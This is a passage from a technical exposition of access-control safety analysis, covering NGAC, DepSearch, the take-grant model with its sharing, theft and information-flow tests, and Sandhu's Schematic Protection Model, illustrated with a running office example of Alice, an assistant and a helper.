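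The encoding also failed to preserve single ownership. Each relabelling changes one right of one subject, so transferring an object takes one step to give the new owner the own right and another to remove it from the old owner. Nothing forces the second step to follow the first, so an object can end up with two owners, or with none if the old owner's right is removed first. Solworth and Sloan's scheme also had no operations for removing subjects or objects, and Li and Tripunitara expected that adding them would be difficult.

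These objections concern what the scheme can express and do not challenge its claim to decidable safety. They also do not rule out a better encoding, since Li and Tripunitara had to construct theirs from brief comments in the 2004 paper and say only that they do not see how to prevent multiple owners. Their algorithm is the stronger argument against the need for a new scheme, because it decides safety for ordinary ownership rules directly.

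### Next Generation Access Control

The safety question also arises for Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), a newer standard published by the American National Standards Institute that represents permissions as a graph. Edges lead from users to user attributes such as teacher, then to resource attributes, then to resources. The edges between the two kinds of attributes carry rights, so a user can read a file if a path from the user to the file passes through an edge labelled read. In *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*, Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) studied whether commands that change the graph can ever give any user a new path of this kind. Their definition of access ignores NGAC's prohibition edges, so it may count a path as a leak even if a prohibition would block it.

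One restricted version of the access-matrix model has a finite set of possible users, attributes and resources, which makes safety decidable. Each command performs one operation. Unlike in the 1976 Harrison–Ruzzo–Ullman model, a command can test for the absence of an edge. For example, a command might make someone a teacher only if that person is not already a student. The algorithm for this version also assumes that only commands that create edges have conditions, and that every vertex and edge can be deleted unconditionally.

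Under these assumptions, safety is *coNP-complete*, so deciding whether a system is unsafe is NP-complete. If a leak is possible, a short sequence of commands can cause it by first deleting any edges that prevent it and then creating the missing parts of the path.

Tan and colleagues prove hardness using *3-colouring*, the problem of deciding whether three colours are enough to colour a graph's vertices so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. They build a network of user attributes in which a path must visit each vertex in turn and leave it by a red, green or blue exit. Constraints prevent the path from using the same colour for two vertices joined by an edge. A user at one end of the network can gain access to a resource at the other if and only if the graph can be coloured this way.

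Their algorithm starts with a graph of every edge that could ever exist and a list of the pairs of edges that can't exist together. It then searches each *maximal independent set* for a path from the user to the resource. These are the sets of compatible edges that can't be extended without a conflict. If n is the number of entities that could ever exist, the running time is at most a polynomial times 1.45^(n²). Checking every set of edges could mean checking 2^(n²) sets.

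Common policies can come close to this worst case. If each user may be a teacher, a student or a member of staff, but only one of these, ten users give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 maximal sets and a hundred give about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Tan and colleagues conclude that typical NGAC systems may be challenging for their algorithm. But this example is difficult only because the algorithm considers all users' choices together. No edge leads into a user, so a path from one user never passes through another. Removing the other users before each search would leave three sets to check. Exclusions among the attributes themselves, as in the 3-colouring proof, would remain difficult.

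More seriously, the algorithm treats every exclusion as mutual. Suppose one command can make someone a teacher only if they are not a student, but another can make anyone a student. Someone can then become a teacher and then a student. The algorithm rules out this combination, so it would miss a leak that depends on having both attributes. Its answers are reliable only if the commands enforce each exclusion in both directions. Tan and colleagues leave tests on real or synthetic data to future work.

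### Searching for leaks with DepSearch

Where no decision procedure exists, an exhaustive search for leaks wastes time on commands unrelated to the right in question. The DepSearch method uses the dependencies between commands to choose promising sequences. *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (Amthor, 2017) reviews and generalises this method.

DepSearch first builds a graph whose vertices are commands, with an edge from one command to another if the first enters a right that the second tests. It adds an artificial first command, which enters all the rights in the starting matrix, and an artificial last command, which tests for the target right. It then works backwards from the last command, leaving out any commands that cannot contribute.

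DepSearch then follows paths through this graph from the first command to the last. For each path, a constraint solver chooses parameters for the commands, and the program simulates the commands and checks whether the right has leaked. If it hasn't, DepSearch tries another path. For the two-move Turing machine, one path leads from the starting matrix to NEWCELL, which enters q1, then to LEFT, which tests for q1 and enters qf. DepSearch finds the leak as soon as it follows that path.

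Amthor notes that DepSearch cannot confirm safety. But the graph is enough to decide some easy cases. In the earlier machine that writes Y forever, for example, no command enters qf, so no path leads to the last command.

DepSearch was designed to find leaks that appear only after long sequences of commands, each dependent on the one before. Amthor says that it succeeded on such cases in earlier work, but gives no success rates or running times. These cases are hard for a blind search but suit a method that follows dependencies, so success on them is little evidence of how often DepSearch would find leaks in real policies.

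Amthor also adapted the method to SELinux, a Linux security system that assigns a type to every process and file. In Amthor's model, the table of what each type may do is fixed, but a process can change its type. The search therefore looks for a process or other resource that can acquire a type it did not have at the start. When the paper appeared, Amthor had only begun to evaluate this version's speed and success rate and was still working on the part that chooses parameters.

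## The take-grant model and its linear-time test

The take-grant model has four fixed rules for changing rights, and designers cannot add their own commands. Its safety algorithm runs in time proportional to the size of the system, even though subjects can create new subjects and objects without limit. Unlike DepSearch, the algorithm can confirm safety as well as find leaks.

According to Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, researchers developed the take-grant model to explore the limits of the undecidability result. In *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) noted the many stories of people breaking supposedly secure systems within hours. Designers rarely offered proofs of security, and informal arguments often missed the complex ways simple rules can interact.

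### Four rules

A take-grant graph has a vertex for each subject and object. An edge from x to y is labeled with the rights x holds over y and corresponds to cell (x, y) of the access matrix. The rights *take* and *grant* let other rights move. All other rights, such as read, are *inert*, because holding them does not let anyone change the graph.

Objects are passive, so they never apply a rule. But they can hold rights over other vertices, unlike files in the 1976 model, which have no rows in the matrix. A stored list of credentials could be such an object.

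Snyder's *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (1980) gives the rules in the form below, where x, y and z are distinct vertices and α is any nonempty set of rights.

| Rule | What must hold first | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Take | x is a subject with take over y, and y has α over z | x gains α over z |
| Grant | x is a subject with grant over y, and x has α over z | y gains α over z |
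| Create | x is a subject | a new subject or object v appears, and x has α over it |
| Remove | x is a subject with rights over y | x loses α over y |

The take and grant rules copy a right, so the previous holder keeps it. Both rules apply to every right alike, so if the helper has the take right over the assistant, it can take any right the assistant holds, and no rule can limit it to read rights.

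### Edges that work in both directions

A take edge from x to y seems to let rights move only from y to x. But if x and y are both subjects and cooperate, rights can also move from x to y. Suppose x has take over y and also holds a right over z, such as read. Then y can gain that right in four steps:

1. y creates a new object v, with take and grant over it.
2. x takes grant over v from y.
3. x grants the right over z to v.
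4. y takes the right over z from v.

The new object serves as a mailbox where x can put rights and y can take them. In Alice's office, x could be the helper, y the assistant and z a log file that only the helper can read. The helper's take right over the assistant then lets the assistant gain read access to the log.

Rights can also move in either direction along a grant edge. If x has grant over y, and y holds a right over z, then x can create a mailbox v and give y the grant right over v. Then y grants its right over z to v, and x takes that right from v.

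If every vertex is a subject, a vertex p can gain a right over q if and only if a path of take and grant edges, regardless of their directions, connects p to a vertex that already holds that right over q. Snyder credits this result to Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, and the more general theorem, which allows passive objects, to the earlier paper by Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976).

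The 1977 version had an extra rule, "call", and used the names read and write for the rights Snyder calls take and grant. Snyder dropped the call rule and allowed inert rights, so read and write could have their ordinary meanings.

### Paths through passive objects

When a path passes through an object, only the subjects on either side can act, and the directions of the edges start to matter. Four terms describe what these subjects can do.

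An *island* is a largest possible group of subjects connected by take and grant edges, with no objects in between. Any right that one subject in an island holds can reach every other subject in it.

A *bridge* is a path that lets two subjects exchange rights, with only objects between them. To describe one, we can write down its edges in order, using t for take and g for grant. An arrow pointing right means that the path follows the edge forwards, and an arrow pointing left means that it follows the edge backwards. A star allows any number of repetitions, including none. A path from subject u to subject w is a bridge if it fits one of these patterns:

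| Pattern | What u and w can do |
|---|---|
| `t→*` | u can take from w, perhaps after taking further take rights from objects along the way |
| `t←*` | w can take from u in the same way |
| `t→* g→ t←*` | u can obtain grant over an object from which w can take |
| `t→* g← t←*` | w can obtain grant over an object from which u can take |

Rights can cross every bridge in both directions. In the third pattern, u can put a right into the shared object for w to take. To move a right from w to u, u creates a new object v with take and grant rights over it, then puts the grant right over v into the shared object. Then w takes this grant right and uses it to put the right to be moved into v, and u takes that right from v.

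Snyder warns of "false bridges", which connect two subjects but cannot carry a right between them. In `t→ t←`, both subjects can take from the same object, but neither can put anything into it. In `g→ g←`, both can put rights into the object, but neither can take them out.

The other two terms concern the ends of a transfer, where the original holder or final recipient may be passive. A subject *initially spans* to a vertex if a path of the form `t→* g→` leads from the subject to the vertex, so the subject can give rights to the vertex. It *terminally spans* to a vertex if a path of one or more forward take edges leads from the subject to the vertex, so the subject can take the vertex's rights.

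### The can.share theorem

Snyder writes *can.share(α, p, q, G0)* for the statement that some sequence of rule applications, starting from the graph G0, gives p the right α over q. This is true if and only if p already has α over q in G0 or all of the following conditions hold:

1. Some vertex s has α over q in G0.
2. Some subject p′ either is p or initially spans to p.
3. Some subject s′ either is s or terminally spans to s.
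4. A sequence of islands leads from the island containing p′ to the island containing s′, with a bridge between each island and the next.

The sequence can be a single island, with no bridges. If α contains several rights, each needs its own check because different vertices may supply them.

### Can the helper read the payroll file?

Alice has the read right over the payroll file and the grant right over the assistant, and the helper has the take right over the assistant. To find out whether the helper can ever read the file, we let p be the helper, q the file and s Alice.

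If the assistant is an active subject, then Alice, the assistant and the helper form one island, and the helper can get the read right in two steps. Alice grants the right to the assistant, and the helper then takes it from the assistant.

If the assistant is a passive object, Alice and the helper form separate islands. The path from the helper to Alice follows a take edge forwards and a grant edge backwards (`t→ g←`). This fits the fourth bridge pattern, so the answer is still yes. The same two steps work because neither requires the assistant to act.

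Without Alice's grant edge to the assistant, no path of take and grant edges connects her to the helper. Because Alice is still the only holder of the read right, the helper cannot acquire it, whether the assistant is active or passive and however many new subjects anyone creates.

It is not always obvious whether a vertex should count as a subject. Bishop, in *Applying the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives the example of a segment of memory that might be an object while idle and a subject while the computer executes it. The choice can change the answer. Suppose Alice has take over the assistant instead of grant:

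| Alice's right over the assistant | Assistant active | Assistant passive |
|---|---|---|
| grant | yes | yes |
| take | yes | no |
| none | no | no |

An active assistant can create a mailbox, let Alice put the read right into it, and then collect the right for the helper to take. A passive assistant cannot create a mailbox, and Alice and the helper can only take rights from the assistant, so the connection between them is a false bridge.

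Bishop's report also restates the theorem in a simpler form, which accepts any path of take and grant edges between subjects in place of a bridge. This version is wrong because it would return yes for the passive assistant that Alice and the helper can only take from.

### Why the conditions are exact

The conditions are sufficient because they let the right pass from s to p. If s′ and s are different vertices, s′ takes the right from s. The right then moves through islands and across bridges until p′ has it. If p′ and p are different vertices, p′ obtains the grant right over p and uses it to pass the original right to p.

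Showing that the conditions are necessary takes more work. Take and grant only copy rights that some vertex already holds, and create gives rights only over the new vertex. So if p ever gains α over q, some vertex s must have held that right from the start.

Bishop, in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, proves the rest by induction on the number of steps. Suppose that in the last step, p takes the right over q from a vertex z. By then, p must have take over z, and z must have α over q. Reaching each of these results took fewer steps, so the conditions already hold for both. They give two chains of islands and bridges:

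- One leads from p to a subject that can take from z, perhaps by way of other objects.
- The other leads from s′ to z itself or to a subject that can obtain grant over z.

If z is passive, the path between the subjects where these chains meet runs forwards along take edges to z, then backwards along a grant edge and perhaps more take edges. This path is a bridge of the form `t→* g← t←*`, so it joins the two chains into a single chain from p to s′. If z is a subject, the forward take edges alone form a bridge. The argument is similar if the last step is a grant.

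The vertex z may also have been created by one of the steps. Bishop handles this case by omitting the remove steps, which never help anyone gain a right, and moving all the create steps to the beginning. After the create steps, z and any vertices created along with it connect to the original graph by a single edge. The original subject at the other end of that edge can gain any right over q that z can, so it can replace z in the argument.

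### A search in linear time

The theorem leads to a search that starts at the recipient p and builds up a group of subjects that can pass rights on to p. It also gives objects two kinds of mark:

- An object is *takeable* if some subject in the group can take whatever the object holds.
- An object is *linking* if any subject that can take from it can pass rights on to p.

If p is a subject, it is the first member of the group. If p is an object, the search begins with the vertices that have grant over p. Subjects among them join the group, and objects become linking. The search then applies these rules until nothing changes:

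1. If a group member or takeable object has take over a vertex, that vertex becomes takeable.
2. If a grant edge in either direction connects a group member or takeable object to a vertex, that vertex becomes linking.
3. If a vertex has take over a group member or linking object, that vertex becomes linking.

Whenever one of these rules would mark a subject, the subject joins the group instead. At the end, p can gain α over q if and only if p had that right from the start, or a group member or takeable object holds it.

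When the assistant is passive, the search starts with the helper. The first rule makes the assistant takeable, and the second adds Alice to the group because she has a grant edge. Alice can therefore read the payroll file, so the answer is yes. If she has a take edge instead, no rule adds her to the group, because the assistant is takeable but not linking.

An object can receive each mark only once, and a subject can join the group only once. The search therefore checks each edge at most twice from each end, so a graph with a million edges needs at most four million checks. A single search also finds every right over existing vertices that p could ever gain, because the group and the marks do not depend on α or q.

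Some objects need both marks because a bridge may pass through the same object twice. Suppose Alice and the helper can both take from a passive assistant, which has take and grant rights over a passive shared folder. Alice takes the grant right over the folder from the assistant and uses it to put the read right into the folder. The helper takes the take right over the folder from the assistant and uses it to take the read right from the folder.

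The path from the helper to Alice goes through the assistant, the folder and the assistant again. Its pattern, `t→ t→ g← t←`, is a bridge. Snyder's definition of a path allows repeated vertices, but Bishop's requires all vertices to be different, so a test that applied Bishop's definition literally would miss this leak.

### Why unlimited creation does no harm

Take-grant subjects can create vertices without limit, as NEWCELL does in the Turing machine construction, and the resulting graphs can be arbitrarily complex. Snyder shows that a single subject with no edges can produce any finite graph in which no vertex has rights over itself and at least one subject has no incoming edges.

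The first subject creates every other vertex, giving itself grant and every right that any vertex will need over the new one. It then grants these rights to the vertices that should have them and removes any it should not keep. The first subject never has an incoming edge, because take and grant only copy existing rights and no vertex holds any over it.

Take, grant and create steps cannot connect parts of the original graph that were not already connected. Suppose x takes a take or grant right over z from y. Since x already had take over y, and y already had the right over z, a path of take and grant edges already led from x to z. Granting such a right also links only vertices that such a path already connected. A create step connects the new vertex only to its creator. After losing her grant edge, Alice could create any number of subjects, and those could create more, but none of them would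 ever have a path to the helper.

Creating vertices cannot turn a false bridge into a real one, even where a path already exists. Each new vertex begins with a single edge, from its creator, so it cannot lie on a path between two original vertices. New vertices are useful only as mailboxes, and moving a right across one edge or bridge takes at most one mailbox.

*Expressive Power of the Schematic Protection Model* (Sandhu, 1991) makes a related point about a more general model, in which every subject and object has a type. If a subject creates two vertices of the same type, the rules treat them alike, so a safety analysis often needs to consider only one of them.

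Take-grant also cannot compute with its new vertices. In the undecidability proof for systems without deletion, the EXTEND command adds to the record of a computation by testing for two rights and entering different ones. The take rule also tests for two rights, but it can only give x a copy of a right that y already holds over the same vertex z. No rule turns a combination of rights into a new right over an existing vertex, so the rules cannot compute the next symbol on a tape.

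### Are the rules mono-operational?

Bishop's report on sharing rights instead attributes the linear-time result directly to the rules, which "make the model mono-operational", and adds that safety is decidable for any mono-operational system.

The take and grant rules do perform a single primitive operation if they move one right at a time, but the create rule does not. In the notation of the 1976 model, creating a mailbox would require this command:

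```
command MAILBOX(x, v)
    create subject v
    enter take into cell (x, v)
    enter grant into cell (x, v)
end
```

The command has three operations, and splitting it into three commands would change the system. As with NEWCELL, a separate command that enters take into cell (x, v) could not check that x had created v. The helper could then run that command with Alice as v and take any right she holds. If create added vertices without giving anyone rights over them, nobody could use them as mailboxes, and the four-step reversal would fail.

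Bishop's later report, *Applying the Take-Grant Protection Model*, agrees that the rules are "not mono-operational". It instead attributes decidability to the model's four specific rules, which is the better explanation. Even if the rules were mono-operational, the general result for such systems would give only a polynomial bound for a fixed set of commands, not necessarily a linear one.

The other decidable classes of the 1976 model don't cover take-grant either. Subjects can create vertices without limit, so take-grant falls outside the class without creation. Leaving out the remove rule makes the system monotonic, but the decidable monotonic class allows only one test per command, and take tests two rights. Sandhu notes that all known translations of take-grant into the 1976 model need commands with at least two tests. The linear-time algorithm therefore depends on what these four rules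 do, and adding a fifth could invalidate it.

### Everyone on the path cooperates

The can.share test assumes what Snyder calls "perfect cooperation from all users", meaning that any subject that has to take, grant or create something for the right to move does so. A yes therefore means that the right can spread if all of these subjects act, though any of them might refuse. In the office with the grant edge, Alice can protect the payroll file by never granting the assistant the read right. Snyder gives a separate test for rights that someone can obtain without the owner's help.

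Reversing an edge requires more cooperation than using it normally. If the helper has the take right over an active assistant, it can take the assistant's rights without the assistant's cooperation. A right can move from the helper to the assistant only if the assistant creates a mailbox and the helper puts the right into it.

A no answer means that the subjects cannot bring about the transfer, even if they all conspire, provided the graph is accurate and only the four rules can change it.

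The assumption that subjects cooperate is plausible because the subjects in a computer are often programs. Sandhu describes the worst case as a system full of cooperating Trojan horses, programs that secretly act against their users' wishes, that spread rights as far as possible. If one runs with Alice's rights, it can grant the assistant access to the payroll file without Alice's knowledge.

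## Theft, conspiracy and information flow in take-grant graphs

The can.share test shows whether the helper could ever get the right to read the payroll file if everyone cooperated. Alice may also want to know whether the helper can get that right without her cooperation, how many subjects would have to take part, and whether the payroll figures could reach the helper even if the right cannot.

### Theft

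Snyder defines *can.steal(α, p, q, G0)* as true if p lacks the right α over q in G0 and some sequence of rules gives it to p without any vertex that holds the right in G0 ever granting it. All other vertices may cooperate fully, and the original holders may help in other ways. In one of Snyder's graphs, an owner has to give the thief the take right over another vertex that also holds α over q. He allows this because someone could dupe the owner into it, but says a definition that barred owners from acting at all would also be reasonable.

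Theft is possible if and only if all of these conditions hold:

1. In G0, p does not have α over q.
2. Some subject p′ either is p or initially spans to p.
3. Some vertex s has α over q in G0, and p′ can gain take over s. In other words, can.share(take, p′, s, G0) is true.

The third condition is necessary because only the original holders have the right at first, and they do not grant it. The first new copy must therefore come from the take rule, which requires a subject to have the take right over one of those holders.

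In Alice's original office, where she has grant over the assistant and the helper has take over it, sharing is possible but theft is not. Nobody has take over Alice, and no rule can produce that right. Small changes to the office give different answers:

| Who can read the file at the start | Who has take over Alice | Can the helper gain the right? | Can the helper steal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | nobody | yes | no |
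| Alice | the helper | yes | yes |
| Alice and the assistant | nobody | yes | yes |

In the last case, the assistant is also an original holder, and the helper can take the right from it. If nobody has a take edge to any current holder of a right, nobody can steal that right.

### Counting conspirators

Snyder counts every subject that applies at least one rule as a conspirator. To find the smallest number needed, he defines an *access set* for each subject, containing the subject and every vertex to which it initially or terminally spans. Without help, the subject can give rights to the vertices to which it initially spans and take rights from those to which it terminally spans.

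For example, suppose the assistant is active, and Alice and the helper both have take over it:

| Subject | Access set |
|---|---|
| Helper | helper, assistant |
| Assistant | assistant |
| Alice | Alice, assistant |

The *conspiracy graph* has one vertex for each subject. An edge joins two subjects if their access sets share a vertex through which a right can pass. A right cannot pass through a shared vertex if both subjects can only take from it, or if both can only grant to it, unless the vertex is one of the two subjects and can therefore act for itself.

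Alice and the helper share only the assistant, and both can only take from it, so no edge joins them. Each has an edge to the assistant, so the shortest path from the helper to Alice has three vertices. The transfer therefore needs three conspirators, including the assistant, which has to create the mailbox. If Alice has grant over the assistant instead, an edge joins her to the helper, and two conspirators are enough.

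In general, the path starts at a subject that is p or initially spans to p. It ends at a subject that holds the right or terminally spans to a holder. Snyder proves that the number of vertices on the shortest such path equals the minimum number of conspirators. If one subject qualifies as both the start and the end, it can act alone, as the helper can when the assistant can already read the file.

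Budd and Lipton's earlier lower bound on the number of conspirators used the edges at each vertex. For one family of graphs it gave 0, although the transfer needs n + 2.

Building the conspiracy graph for n subjects takes about n² operations, and Snyder left open whether a faster method exists. He also left open how to work out afterwards who had conspired, since the conspirators may have removed the rights they used.

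### When the information moves but the right does not

Someone can learn the contents of a file without having the right to read it. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) calls the transfer of a right *de jure* and the transfer of information alone *de facto*. In its example, two users, Baker and Charlie, can each read and write their own personal file, and both can read and write a shared mailbox file. Charlie copies his file into the mailbox, and Baker reads the copy.

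The graph has no take or grant edges, so can.share is false and Baker can never gain the right to read Charlie's file. A copy of the file is not as good as the right to read it, because the copy may be incomplete or inaccurate and does not show later changes.

Bishop and Snyder describe such transfers with four rules. Each rule adds an *implicit* read edge from x to z, meaning that information from z can reach x.

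| Rule | What must hold first | Which vertices must be subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Post | x can read y, and z can write to y | x and z |
| Pass | y can write to x and can read z | y |
| Spy | x can read y, and y can read z | x and y |
| Find | y can write to x, and z can write to y | y and z |

De facto rules can use an implicit edge as if it were a read right, but the take and grant rules cannot copy it because it is not a right.

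For Baker and Charlie, the post rule adds an implicit edge from Baker to Charlie, and the spy rule then adds one from Baker to Charlie's file. The order matters because if Charlie first uses the pass rule, the new edge leads from the mailbox to his file. The spy rule cannot then add an edge from Baker to the file, because the middle vertex would be the mailbox, which is passive.

When rights do not change, p can learn the contents of q if p has the read right over q or if a suitable path leads from p to q. At each step of the path, either the vertex closer to p is a subject that can read the next vertex, or the next vertex is a subject that can write to the closer one. Two passive objects in a row therefore block the path.

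Bishop and Snyder's *can.know(p, q, G0)* covers the case where subjects can move both rights and information. It is true if p can gain the read right over q, or if there is a sequence of subjects u₁, …, uₙ such that:

1. u₁ is p, or can write to p after taking any rights it needs (`t→* w→`).
2. uₙ is q, or can read q after taking any rights it needs (`t→* r→`).
3. A bridge or a *connection* joins each subject to the next.

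A connection is a path that fits one of these patterns, where u is the subject closer to p and w is the next subject:

| Pattern | How information gets from w to u |
|---|---|
| `t→* r→` | u reads from w |
| `w← t←*` | w writes to u |
| `t→* r→ w← t←*` | w writes to a vertex that u can read |

Bridges carry information as well as rights, because the subject at one end can create a file and pass rights over it to the subject at the other end. The tests for can.know and can.share both take linear time. Exchanging read and write throughout the can.know test gives a test for whether p can send information to q.

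In *The Sharing of Rights and Information*, Bishop works through a graph that combines both kinds of transfer. An office version could look like this:

- Bob has grant over the helper and can read a log.
- The assistant can write to the log and has take over Alice.
- Alice can read the payroll file.

The assistant takes the read right over the payroll file from Alice without any action on her part, and Bob grants the helper the right to read the log. The assistant then copies the payroll figures into the log, where the helper reads them. The helper can never acquire the read right over the payroll file itself, because no path of take and grant edges connects the helper to Alice or the assistant.

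*Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* defines a separate test for such cases, *can.snoop*, which is true if the snooper can steal the read right, or can learn the information without help from the target or anyone who can already read it. Bishop illustrates this with an employee who keeps the key to a vault of sensitive documents in her locked desk. The chief of building security has a master key to the desks, so he can copy the vault key and read the documents. A colleague can read them over the employee's shoulder while the partition between their desks is away for repair. The *can.know* test is true for both, but *can.snoop* is true only for the security chief, because the colleague depends on the employee reading where others can see.

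The test therefore treats carelessness as cooperation, so a no from can.snoop does not rule out leaks that the employee never intended.

Bishop also extends the conspiracy graph to information by adding to each access set the vertices that a subject can read or write after taking rights. He concludes that stealing information never requires more conspirators than stealing the right to it, and sometimes requires fewer.

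### Changing the rules to fit a policy

In *Applying the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Bishop expresses security policies in terms of can.share, can.steal, can.know and can.snoop. He then checks whether the take, grant, create and remove rules can turn a graph that satisfies the policy into one that violates it. For the three policies below, he had to change the rules.

| Policy | Bishop's condition on the graph | Main change to the rules |
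|---|---|---|
| Complete isolation | no bridge or connection joins two subjects | creators get no take, grant, read or write over new subjects |
| Owner-controlled sharing | no take edge touches a subject | creators get no take over new subjects, and new subjects get grant over all existing ones |
| Multilevel hierarchy | no bridge or connection joins two levels | take and grant leave out rights that would break the hierarchy |

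Complete isolation makes all four tests false for every pair. The original take and grant rules preserve it, since they cannot build a bridge or connection where none exists. The create rule can build one, because a subject may give itself the take right over a new subject. Bishop's change prevents this, but also rules out some harmless graphs that the original rules could reach, such as one in which two unconnected subjects can read the same file. He considers the policy too restrictive to be interesting.

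Under owner-controlled sharing, subjects can share rights and information, but nobody can steal either. Bishop first treats anyone who holds a right as its owner. His changes seem to leave a gap, because a subject can still create a passive object and keep the take right over it. If Alice grants that object her read right, the object becomes a holder, and its creator can take the right from it. This is theft by Snyder's definition. In a second version, Bishop makes ownership a separate right that nobody can grant, and only an object's owner can grant rights over it.

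A multilevel hierarchy, as used for classified documents, gives each subject and object a security level and a set of categories. Information may flow only upwards, so nobody may read from a higher level or write to a lower one. Bishop (1981), in *Hierarchical Take-Grant Protection Systems*, had developed restricted take and grant rules for hierarchies. In the later report, he finds that banning all bridges and connections between levels is probably too strict, because it also blocks rights that the policy does not concern. He instead allows transfers across levels but removes the forbidden rights from them.

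As printed, the new grant rule appears to have its two cases reversed. When a higher subject grants rights to a lower one, the rule removes write but leaves read, so the lower subject could gain read access to a higher-level file. Swapping the cases fixes this.

*Theft of Information* adds a policy that allows information to be released but not rights. For example, a server may answer questions about who is using a computer without letting anyone else query the system directly. Bishop requires that only the server have rights over the protected resource, and that no take or grant edge touch the server, except possibly one between it and the resource. Information can then leave the resource only if the server acts.

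Changing the rules can invalidate the theorems behind the four tests. Since no two real systems have the same rules, Bishop suggests looking for "meta-theorems" that would supply the right conditions for any given set of rules, but he does not provide any.

### How much cooperation to assume

Bishop and Snyder concede that assuming full cooperation may be prudent but is perhaps not very realistic. They suggest relaxing the assumption by testing for theft or by counting conspirators. The count measures how likely a transfer is, since a large group is harder to recruit than a small one.

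In *Hierarchical Protection Systems*, Wu (1981) models organisations as trees and other hierarchies, and holds that stealing is not an issue in them because of their built-in limits. Bishop objects that Wu's protocols rely on subjects not using the underlying rules directly. In his counterexample, a superior gives a subordinate the take right over the subordinate's own manager. Bishop therefore changes the take and grant rules so that nobody can gain the take right over someone higher in the tree.

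Counting conspirators only partly answers the criticism, because the count treats all subjects alike. Three programs under one attacker's control may be easier to recruit than one careful accountant. The count also does not show whether the owner is a conspirator. In Alice's original office, the helper needs only two conspirators, one of whom is Alice.

The theft test accounts for the owner, but it assumes that everyone else cooperates fully. It also excludes every grant of the right by an original holder, even one made by a Trojan horse running with the holder's rights. Alice would need can.share to detect this danger, because can.steal is false for her original office.

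If Alice trusts some subjects not to act, she can treat them as passive objects and run the ordinary can.share search, which still takes linear time. Like Li and Tripunitara's test for discretionary access control, the search then excludes changes that trusted subjects start but still detects rights that others can take from them.

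## Typed models between the access matrix and take-grant

Typed models come close to providing the meta-theorems Bishop wanted, which would cover many sets of rules at once. In these models, every subject and object has a permanent type, such as user or file, and designers write the rules for what each type can do and which types it can create. If the rules never delete anything, and no chain of creations leads from a type back to itself, an algorithm can decide safety whatever the other rules are.

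Sandhu developed the Schematic Protection Model (SPM) to express many more policies than take-grant can, while still allowing an efficient safety analysis.

### Tickets, links and filters

*The Schematic Protection Model* (Sandhu, 1988) represents a right over a particular subject or object as a *ticket*. Alice's right to read the payroll file, for example, is the ticket Payroll/read. Only subjects can hold tickets, so a passive container of rights, such as a directory, counts as a subject.

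A subject X can copy a ticket to a subject Z if all of these conditions hold:

1. X holds the ticket with a copy flag, much like the one in Lampson's table.
2. There is a *link* from X to Z. The designer decides which tickets create a link, but they must be tickets for X or Z that X or Z holds. In take-grant, for instance, a link exists if X has grant over Z or Z has take over X.
3. The *filter function* for that kind of link lets tickets of this type pass from X's type to Z's type.

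Filters can impose limits that take-grant cannot. For example, they can let assistants give helpers the right to read log files but not payroll files.

Subjects can also *demand* tickets if the rules allow it. If insiders can demand read tickets for internal documents, every insider can read every such document, including any written later.

In one of Sandhu's examples, outsiders can read a department's internal documents only if they get a ticket from the department head or from a senior member the head has authorised. The head authorises senior members by giving them a right called broadcast, which links its holder to everyone. Filters then let read tickets pass from the head and senior members to outsiders. Junior members can read the documents but can never give anyone a ticket, because no filter allows it.

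An analyst can also use filters to express trust. To assume that the department head never gives documents to outsiders, the analyst removes read tickets from the filter between those two types and runs the ordinary safety test. The real system does not have to enforce this restriction, so the result is only as reliable as the assumption. Filters treat everyone of the same type alike, so trusting one department head but not another requires two types.

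The *can-create* relation lists which types can create which others. For each pair, a *create-rule* states which tickets the parent and child receive at creation. These tickets must be for the parent or the child, so creating a subject directly affects only those two.

### One child of each type is enough

Safety is easy to decide if nobody creates anything. An algorithm copies tickets wherever the rules allow until nothing changes, then checks who holds the ticket in question. For fixed types and rules, the running time grows at most as the fifth power of the number of subjects.

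Sandhu's algorithm handles creation by *unfolding* the starting state. Each subject creates one child of every type it can create, and those children do the same. One child of each type can collect all the tickets that several would have received, because the rules treat siblings of the same type alike and subjects never lose tickets. If the can-create relation has no cycles, no type can appear twice in a line of descent, so the unfolding ends. The algorithm then copies tickets wherever the rules allow.

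To prove that this is enough, Sandhu assigns a stand-in to every subject and object that could exist. Those in the starting state stand in for themselves. If X creates a child of another type, the child's stand-in is the child of that type that X's stand-in created during the unfolding.

In any sequence of operations in the real system, all the create operations can come first, because creation depends only on types. We then drop them and replace every name in the remaining operations with its stand-in. The stand-ins have the same types, so the filters allow the same copies. By induction on the number of copies, the stand-ins also hold all the corresponding tickets, so the necessary links exist. Therefore, if a subject can acquire a ticket in the real system, its stand-in can acquire the corresponding ticket in the unfolded one.

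For a fixed set of types and rules, the whole computation takes time polynomial in the number of initial subjects, but the time can be exponential in the number of types. If 20 types are ordered so that each can create all the later ones, a single subject of the first type unfolds into 2¹⁹ = 524,288 subjects. Sandhu notes that this growth occurs only if the can-create relation is dense.

### When a type can create itself

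The unfolding would never end if users could create users. Sandhu allows this kind of cycle, which he calls a loop, as long as the create-rule is *attenuating*, meaning that the child is no more powerful than its parent. Such a rule must satisfy two conditions:

- The parent receives every ticket that the child receives.
- Whenever the parent receives a ticket for the child, it also receives the corresponding ticket for itself.

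Suppose everyone is linked to any subject that holds a right called pickup over itself. If a new child received this right but its parent lacked it, the child could obtain tickets that the parent could not. Under an attenuating rule, the parent also receives pickup over itself, so it can stand in for the child. The algorithm ignores loops during the main unfolding. At the end, each subject that can create another subject of its own type does so once, in case this gives the parent new tickets.

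Sandhu conjectured that most, if not all, schemes of practical interest can meet these restrictions. His evidence was that he had failed to construct a realistic scheme that could not. This evidence is weak because it comes from examples he designed himself rather than a survey of systems in use.

### When helpers can create assistants

In a typed version of Alice's office, users can create assistants and assistants can create helpers. A creator receives grant over the new subject, and links work as in take-grant. The filters let a user give an assistant a read ticket with the copy flag, and let an assistant give a helper a read ticket without the flag. No other tickets can pass between subjects.

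Suppose Alice can read the payroll file and has no rights over the existing assistant, while the existing helper has take over that assistant. The unfolded state has six subjects:

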